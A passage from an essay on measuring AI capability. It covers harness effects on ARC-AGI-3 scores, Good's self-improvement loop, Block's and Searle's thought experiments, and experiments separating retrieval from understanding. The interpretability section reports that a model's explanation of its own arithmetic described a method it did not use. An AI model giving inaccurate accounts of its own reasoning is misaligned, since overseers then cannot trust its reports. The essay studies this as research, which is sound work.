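| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different rows, but the gap is large in every row. Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with its reasoning set to "none" in the Adapter than with it set to the maximum in the Standard harness. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

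With the Standard harness, Astra is in something like Otto's position, because it has to rely on a notebook. The 62.7% figure measures how well it can learn a game while also deciding, at every move, what it will need to know later. Keeping good notes is a skill, and Astra was good at it. It invented a shorthand that could fit the turn and the player's position, direction and inventory into a single short line. The 99.9% figure measures how well Astra learns a game when its earlier thinking remains available. The Adapter supplies no advice about the games and no outside knowledge.

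OpenAI had argued for including such features before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly. OpenAI's engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. They concluded that tests rarely measure a model in isolation.

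OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is sound. The human testers kept their train of thought between moves, so a comparison with people seems fairer if the model does too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons between models fair. That is also a good reason, but it applies to comparing models with each other, not with people. ARC Prize now reports and labels the two results separately.

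Scores can easily be reported without the harness that produced them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed one score per model, including 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the harness beside it.

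Other harnesses contribute much more than memory. *ARC-AGI-3* tested one that a team had built with knowledge of a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game Opus scored 0.0% with or without it. Its builders had evidently supplied strategies that suited some games and not others, so the 97.1% reflects their intelligence as well as the model's. *ARC-AGI-3* also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, with no contribution from the model.

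ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict where patrols would go, and check those predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no computer to program. That is right for a comparison with the testers, but Astra made the tools itself during the game, which is very different from using a harness with a built-in strategy.

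### Choosing the boundary

The score for a person alone is the right one to use when the tool might be missing or wrong. A pilot has to be able to land when the autopilot fails. An editor who uses an AI assistant to check facts has to know enough to recognise a bad answer. The experiments with reviews and birds suggest that this knowledge largely decides whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. A school that wants to know what its pupils have learned should test them without the chatbot, as Bastani and colleagues did.

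To measure what someone can get done, the person and the tool should be assessed together. Bingley and colleagues argue that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, a test that makes people work alone underrates those who normally solve problems with others. The same reasoning applies to someone who normally works with an assistant. It also explains why Hong and colleagues tested beginners with models, since a model's high score on a written exam would not have shown whether a beginner could use its advice in the lab.

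Someone comparing two companies' models needs to test both with the same harness, while someone deciding which to buy needs to test each with the harness it will have in use. Testing whether a new model is better than the last also requires keeping the harness fixed, because otherwise a better memory system may be mistaken for a better model.

For Good's loop, the widest boundary is the right one, because the next AI system is designed by a whole laboratory, including its engineers, models, harnesses and computers. The loop continues if the laboratory becomes better at that work. The gain can come from a model or from a harness, since the laboratory keeps the harness between rounds, so the calculator and the implanted chip count equally here. But whether people can still judge the designs they approve depends on what the engineers themselves understand, and that understanding could decline,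 as the Turkish pupils' did, while the laboratory's results improved.

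## Retrieval and understanding: the philosophical arguments

An engineer who approves a design because an AI assistant recommended it may be right without understanding why. The assistant may not understand why either. It may have retrieved the design from stored ones, or it may have understood how the parts of the problem depend on one another well enough to work out a new one. Retrieval and understanding can produce identical answers, and philosophers disagree about whether anything beyond the answers matters.

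### Good on recall and meaning

In his 1965 paper, Good estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime. A machine of his day could already store that many without much difficulty, but finding the right one was hard. He compared remembering somebody's name to searching a library with index terms. The clues that come to mind, such as where we met the person and what they do, work like index terms of different weights, and the brain checks them against many memories at once. When we recall the right name, we also recall further clues that make us sure of it.

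A search like this depends on estimating how likely a memory is, given the clues. The simplest learning machines of the time estimated probabilities by counting how often things had occurred together. Good saw that counting would not be enough. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, too many for any practical sample of language to cover, and people can judge pairs they have never seen. Someone who has never connected "ferry" with "fare" can still see that they belong together as "bus" and "fare" do. Good suggested that a machine should group words that occur in similar contexts into "clumps". "Ferry" and "bus" would fall into one clump, perhaps called "vehicle", and the machine would apply what it had learned about bus fares to ferries.

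He had a similar worry about chess. A program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called a "hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions. This would make memorised openings useless, but the general principles of the game would still apply.

Good also gave the machine a theory of meaning, mainly because storing exact wording is wasteful. Suppose there are 100 ways to state each fact. A machine that stores wordings needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two facts, while one that stores meanings needs only one. The figure of 100 was a guess, but the saving would be large for any reasonable number. This saving would also explain why people remember what a text meant long after they forget its wording.

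As a first attempt at a formula, he represented the meaning of a statement by its effect on what the hearer thinks next. For each possible next thought, one takes the logarithm of

P(thought, after hearing the statement) / P(thought, after hearing its denial).

Suppose a traveller has a 40% chance of thinking next of the bus after hearing that the ferry is cancelled, and a 5% chance after hearing that it is running. The ratio is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3. The full list of such values, for every thought and every state of mind, represents what "the ferry is cancelled" means to that traveller.

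Good thought that explaining recall would help to explain understanding, so he did not treat the two as opposites. But a bare store of past cases had no way to deal with new cases and no practical way to hold the old ones.

### Block's conversation machine

Suppose a machine could store an answer to everything anyone might ask, whatever resources that required. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply a capacity to behave in certain ways. The best-known version of that idea comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block refined this version into the claim that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

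His machine works as follows.

1. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might give the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
2. The judge types a first sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
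3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

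Block rejected the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents did to produce it. The machine with the list would be unintelligent wherever the list came from, even if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because the machine only matches strings of text.

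If Block is right, a machine and a person can have the same capacity to reply yet differ completely in intelligence, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His argument rules out only processing as simple as looking things up. On his view, a machine need not think as people do, and Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles could be fully intelligent.

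### The size of the table

If a conversation is 100 words long and each word can be any of 10,000, there are up to 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Most of those conversations are gibberish, and a better arrangement can avoid much of the repetition. Block described a branching version of the machine that stores just one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point, so only the judge's words multiply the possibilities. If the judge types 50 of the 100 words, the table needs up to 10²⁰⁰ replies. It needs as many replies as there are atoms in the universe by the judge's 20th word. Block also suggested restricting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words, but the table would still reach that size by about the judge's 27th word.

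Block's own rough figure for an hour was 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse. He was less convincing when he suggested that a version of the machine might be physically possible. One suggestion was that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit inside something the size of a head, but this is speculation about physics. Another was to combine a smaller table with conversational tricks and aim only to do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and loses track of the conversation, but that machine would no longer work by lookup alone.

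Stuart Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates how long a test a machine could pass from memory, given the physical limits on storing and moving information. Shieber's *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at no more than a few seconds. So Block's table gives no reason to suspect that a real system that converses well for an hour is only looking up its replies. Elsewhere Shieber argues that a Turing test can reveal the extra conditions philosophers place on intelligence. Such a test can be excellent evidence of intelligence without defining it.

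The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested amending the definition to account for the size of the table, so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that explodes exponentially. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it places a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If it requires only delaying the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might meet it. If it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, people might fail, since human thinking may also work only because the problems are short enough.

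### Searle's Chinese room

Philosophers often discuss Block's machine alongside a thought experiment published a year earlier in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could draw similar conclusions from stored information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers said the program understood the stories.

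Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the rules a program. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story or his answers mean. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand the story either.

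The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this man could discuss the story fluently in Chinese while having nothing to say about it in English. His ignorance in English shows that the English speaker doesn't understand the story, but leaves open whether something else in him does. Searle thought it absurd that a second, Chinese-speaking system in the man could understand, since it would know only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". But that is what the man knows about the symbols, and the dispute is about whether the system knows more. Searle made a similar complaint about his critics,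 that they assume the system understands because it gives the right answers.

The robot reply is that the program needs contact with the world. If the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to something partly because of how that thing causes people to use it. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Again, this shows only that the man doesn't understand. Searle's stronger answer is that anyone who says the robot understands *because* of its camera has accepted that running the right program is not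 enough, and the claim that it is enough was the one he set out to refute.

Block and Searle both describe something that converses well without understanding, but Block objects to one very simple way of producing answers, while Searle objects to every program, however sophisticated. Suppose engineers write a program that learns Chinese from examples, forms plans and corrects its own mistakes. Block's argument allows that this program could be intelligent, and he adds in a note that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Searle would put its rules in the room and say that it understands nothing. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine, but held that thinking requires causal powers equal to the brain's, which no program can supply by itself. He saw no reason to believe that a program even contributes to understanding.

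This difference also limits an objection in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021). The paper treats the rule book as a lookup table and points out that a table of that size would be unmanageable for the man inside. If the room answered too slowly, nobody would mistake him for a Chinese speaker. This would be a serious practical problem for Block's table. But Searle's rules can be those of any program, including an efficient one, and Searle can imagine the man working faster if the pace is too slow.

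### Understanding as a grasp of dependence

Neither Block nor Searle says much about what understanding consists of. Block wished he could say more about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks, and Searle mostly relies on clear cases, such as his own understanding of English. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have tried to be more specific.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a child whose father tells him that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The father is right and the child believes him, so the child knows why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why it happened. An electrician could say whether the house would have burned if a fuse had cut the current, or if the wire had run through brick instead of beside dry timber.

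On a common account, this ability separates the electrician from the child. James Woodward, in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, argues that a good explanation lets us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Stephen Grimm describes understanding as grasping how one thing depends on another, which lets a person anticipate what would change if some factor were different. Alison Hills adds that someone who understands why a conclusion follows can draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons have changed. Philosophers disagree about whether grasping is just a set of abilities like these or requires more, such as a mental model of the subject.

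Block's table is a problem for the view that understanding is just the abilities. The table would contain a sensible reply to every "what if" question that anyone could type in an hour, so on this view it would understand fires. Anyone who finds that absurd has to add, as Block did, that the answers must come from the right sort of process. Any store of answers that could really exist would leave out most questions, so it doesn't raise the same problem. A new "what if" question therefore has some chance of revealing that a system relies on stored answers, and experiments on AI systems make use of this.

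### Why a short rule is evidence of understanding

A system that answers far more questions than it could store answers to must generate those answers from something shorter. A table of the products of every pair of six-digit numbers would have 810 billion entries. The rules of long multiplication fit on a page and also work for seven-digit numbers. They are short because they use the way each digit contributes to the product.

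A rule much shorter than its data must have captured some structure in them, because data without structure almost never have a short rule. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ descriptions that are at least 20 bits shorter. So in any language fixed in advance, fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. If a theory shortens the data by thousands of bits, counting the length of the theory and its list of exceptions, the saving is very unlikely to be due to chance.

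Aaronson applied this kind of reasoning to conversation. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) accepts that a lookup table could pass a Turing test in principle, but points out that the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To prove that computers can never pass, someone would therefore have to show that no program is much more efficient than the table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* reports Aaronson's view that if a compact, efficient program did pass, it would be hard to explain its success without supposing that it could learn, reason and form abstract representations. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) concludes that human minds cannot be lookup tables, because people hold conversations that no table in the universe could cover. A large language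 model stores roughly a trillion numbers, which is too few for a table of conversations, though it may have memorised many passages.

Compression is not the same as understanding, however. A program that makes text files smaller exploits repeated words and common letters without capturing anything the text is about. Even a rule about the right subject can capture a correlation and miss the cause. A falling barometer usually precedes a storm, so a rule linking the two would shorten a set of weather records. But someone who knew only that rule might try to prevent a storm by pushing the needle up. The rule can be used to predict what comes next, but not what would happen if something were changed, which is what matters for understanding.

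The two are closer when the data include experiments. If the records contained many cases of people moving the needle by hand, the barometer rule would need a long list of exceptions, and a rule based on air pressure would be shorter. A system that has to compress the results of many different interventions therefore benefits from representing what depends on what.

### The kind of understanding an explosion needs

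Good's loop requires designs that do not exist yet. A store could supply the design for the next machine only if somebody else had already worked it out and put it there. Such a store might release a hundred designs in a row, each better than the last, and look from outside like an intelligence explosion, but the sequence would end when the stored designs ran out.

Engineers still rely heavily on retrieval, since most new machines combine familiar parts. But choosing a combination requires judging how the parts would behave together, and there is no stored answer for a combination nobody has tried. The same applies to Good's 1962 plan to teach a machine its own construction before asking it for a better one. A machine that had merely stored its blueprint could list its parts, but to improve the design it would have to work out what would happen if a part were different.

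Evolution produced the human brain through variation and selection, without any understanding, so understanding isn't strictly necessary for improving intelligence. A machine could likewise propose changes blindly and keep those that passed a test, and it might improve substantially this way if tests were quick and inexpensive. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years. The better a designer can predict the effect of a change, the fewer candidates it has to build, which matters most when each candidate is an AI model that takes months to train. An intelligence explosion could in principle run on blind trials, but where trials are slow or expensive, a *rapid* one probably requires some understanding of how a system's performance depends on its design.

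The self-improvement loop doesn't need conscious comprehension. Suppose the program in Searle's room designs computer chips. He hands out symbols without knowing that they describe a chip, and engineers outside build it. The chip works as well as it would if he had understood the symbols. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so even if he is right that the room lacks understanding, this makes no difference to its output. His conclusion therefore gives no reason to expect the loop to fail. The word "understanding" can also apply without consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject the connection Searle makes between the two can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

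Good was willing to treat understanding as a practical matter. He thought it possible that "the evolutionary function of meaning and understanding is economy". If so, developers who want new designs from limited memory and computing time have a reason to build machines that grasp how things depend on one another, and they can do so without settling whether those machines are aware of anything.

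## Tests that separate retrieval from understanding in AI systems

No model could store a table like Block's, but a large one can store a great many worked answers, and most of the problems people give it already have public answers. Researchers can test how much a model relies on stored answers by altering a familiar problem, asking the model to use a concept it has just defined, setting a problem that nobody has solved, or examining the computation inside the model. A model can pass some of these tests by retrieval, and it may fail them for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

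### Contamination

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on much of the public internet, where people discuss popular benchmarks. A contaminated score isn't necessarily too high, since the model might have worked out the answers without having seen them, but nobody can tell from the score alone.

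SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, is a well-documented case. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a bug report and writes a fix that must pass a set of tests. The projects and their programmers' own fixes are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the company was abandoning the benchmark, which it had released in 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard or faulty. It audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that leading models had been trained on some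 of the problems. The Chinese edition of the announcement, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), compares this to handing out the questions and answers before an exam.

Each fault makes the other worse. Suppose a test accepts a fix only if it uses a particular function name, which the fault report never mentions. A good programmer will probably fail, but a model that remembers the original fix will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the original fixes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later *Separating signal from noise* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

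### Changing a familiar problem

If a model has memorised a problem, changing the details should reveal that. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried this with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. The steps needed to solve each question stayed the same, so a model that understood the original should have done about as well on the new versions.

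They also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, a boy picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, and five of the last batch are rather small. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
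| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o's performance, but the irrelevant clauses sharply reduced the performance of every model in the table. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and colleagues criticised the statistics, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant on their critics' assumptions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change.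 The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained four of the eight changes. With only 100 underlying questions, the retest could easily have missed a small real drop in the other 12 models, but a small drop would not support a sweeping claim about reasoning.

That study did not test the irrelevant clauses, which had produced much larger drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, repeated this part of the experiment with GPT-4o and two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were not public, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. With these, scores fell much as they had in 2024. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the new clauses as irrelevant, and on those the drops were between zero and two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

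Some of the rejected clauses were ambiguous. One said that three of a basketball player's shots had later been confirmed as worth two points rather than three, which plausibly changes the total. But GPT-5.5 may have rejected other clauses because it would have used the number itself. In that case, the filter removed the clauses that mislead models, and the drop would have vanished even if the models reasoned badly. Some of the 2024 errors were also plain mistakes. Small kiwis should still have been counted, and o1-preview reduced a shopper's bill by 10% because prices had been lower the year before. The original drop probably came from a mixture of poor questions and poor reasoning. The same 2024 version of GPT-4o also recovered once the clauses were filtered, so the new result is better evidence of a flaw in the test than of progress since.

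### Making a puzzle longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and increased their size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short method works for any number of discs, but n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the minimum is 31 moves for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

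"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. The argument is that a person who understood how to solve the Tower of Hanoi would not suddenly become unable to use the method at ten discs.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with a great deal of help from Claude Opus, blamed the test, arguing that models had stopped because they were running out of room for their answers and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models did well when Lawsen asked them for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs.

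A long answer can also fail because of occasional slips. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself will complete the 31 moves for five discs 97% of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten discs only 36% of the time. Many people who know the method would do no better with pencil and paper. So the collapse is good evidence that these models could not carry out a long procedure reliably, but much weaker evidence that they did not understand it.

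Lawsen's version has the opposite weakness. Many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could retrieve one. A fairer test would ask for a program that solves a puzzle with unfamiliar rules. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come closer to that, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding programs for them.

### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption works for people but may not work for models.

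"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts examples into valid and invalid, with f* as the correct one. The set of interpretations that people hold, F_h, is small because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any f in F_h that answers them all correctly must be f*. A good exam is made of keystones. But if a model's interpretation can fall outside F_h, the model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

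"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

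The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and later to judge whether that example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in about 2%. But R1 was still often wrong when it used the concepts, making nearly as many mistakes as the other models.

In an automated version of the test covering many subjects, models graded their own answers, and their verdicts differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. That claim seems too strong, since the test also counts careless grading mistakes as failures. In their own example, Claude correctly works out that two people are third cousins and then rejects the answer.

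The study's main weakness is that no people took the same tests. Nobody who understood rhyme would write those lines, but many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of the money or effort already spent on it) fail to spot it in a real story. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates may be out of date. Even for later models, though, a high score on an exam for people is good evidence of understanding only if the model would misunderstand the subject in the ways people do.

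### Two episodes with Erdős problems

A model cannot retrieve the answer to a problem that no one has solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure ones and leave a core of problems that marked the limits of current knowledge.

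In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom's site listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. An earlier post by the mathematician Mark Sellke had more carefully described the problems as "listed as open".

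This was a useful kind of retrieval. A paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or using his wording, so finding it can require recognising that two different statements are equivalent, but it does not require solving the problem.

The second episode was much better designed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when reporting some earlier results. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It could not use the internet but had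 an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) published the first results in September. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which cost $218, and proved another, which cost $247. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, which did not count towards the score. It solved the original two in every attempt, six out of six and four out of four, so those successes were not lucky.

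The 2025 episode is a reason for caution here too, because a problem is called "open" when nobody is known to have solved it. But a forgotten solution is less likely for these problems, because Bloom chose them as especially important and people had used AI over the previous year to search the literature for such solutions. Astra must have drawn on known theorems and methods, as mathematicians do, but unless everyone has missed a published proof, it had to work out how to combine them itself.

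Astra solved almost all of FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers, but only 3% of this set. Its low score here does not show that it relies on retrieval elsewhere, because mathematicians had also failed to solve these 68 problems, and Lean makes them harder still. An OpenAI model's proof for another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

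By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. These solutions will probably end up in the training data of later models, and the problems will then no longer test for originality. Epoch plans to compare later models only on problems that were still open when the models' training data ended.

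### The disputed enzyme discovery

It is harder to tell whether an answer is new when somebody may have worked it out but not published it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched a database for 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidates to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

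Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had used Claude for the past three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared its key findings with the model. Mestre said the group had found the repeating pattern more than a year earlier, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

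NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The similar findings are weak evidence by themselves, because both groups studied natural sequences that contain the pattern. A shared mistake, or a shared detail that the DNA did not determine, would be much stronger evidence of copying. Anthropic could help settle the matter by letting outsiders examine the training data and the agents' records. Researchers could also ask Claude about the enzyme without giving it the database. If Claude described the repeating pattern, it would have to be remembering it.

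Even if Claude worked independently, the result is modest evidence of understanding. Earlier research had identified the enzyme. Spotting an unusual pattern beside it takes some knowledge of what is normal, but nobody has yet established what the system does. A much better test would be to explain how the system works and correctly predict what happens when someone alters one part.

### Looking inside the model

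Another approach is to examine how a model produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because a single unit in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, they built a substitute that imitates parts of the model with "features". Each feature responds to something a person can recognise, such as Texas. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model chose its next word.

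Researchers traced how the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than the trace because it shows that the model was using the intermediate step. The trace also included a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so both an association and a two-step inference contributed to the answer.

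The model also combined retrieval and computation when doing arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to find the last digit. The second path worked something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right, which is another reason not to infer understanding from a good explanation.

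Smaller models allow a more complete analysis. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny model to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the model got those pairs right and failed on the rest, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it got nearly all the pairs right. The researchers worked out the trigonometric method it had learned and could follow its shift from stored answers to this general procedure.

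Nobody has done anything comparable for a system like Astra. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples they published are successes. The substitute imitates the model imperfectly, and it doesn't explain how the model selects the earlier words it uses. Each trace covers the choice of a single word, while each of Astra's two benchmark solutions took at least 15 hours.

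A system may also use intermediate steps without understanding. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it can retrieve the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Still, chaining stored facts lets a system answer questions whose answers it never stored.

### What present systems can work out

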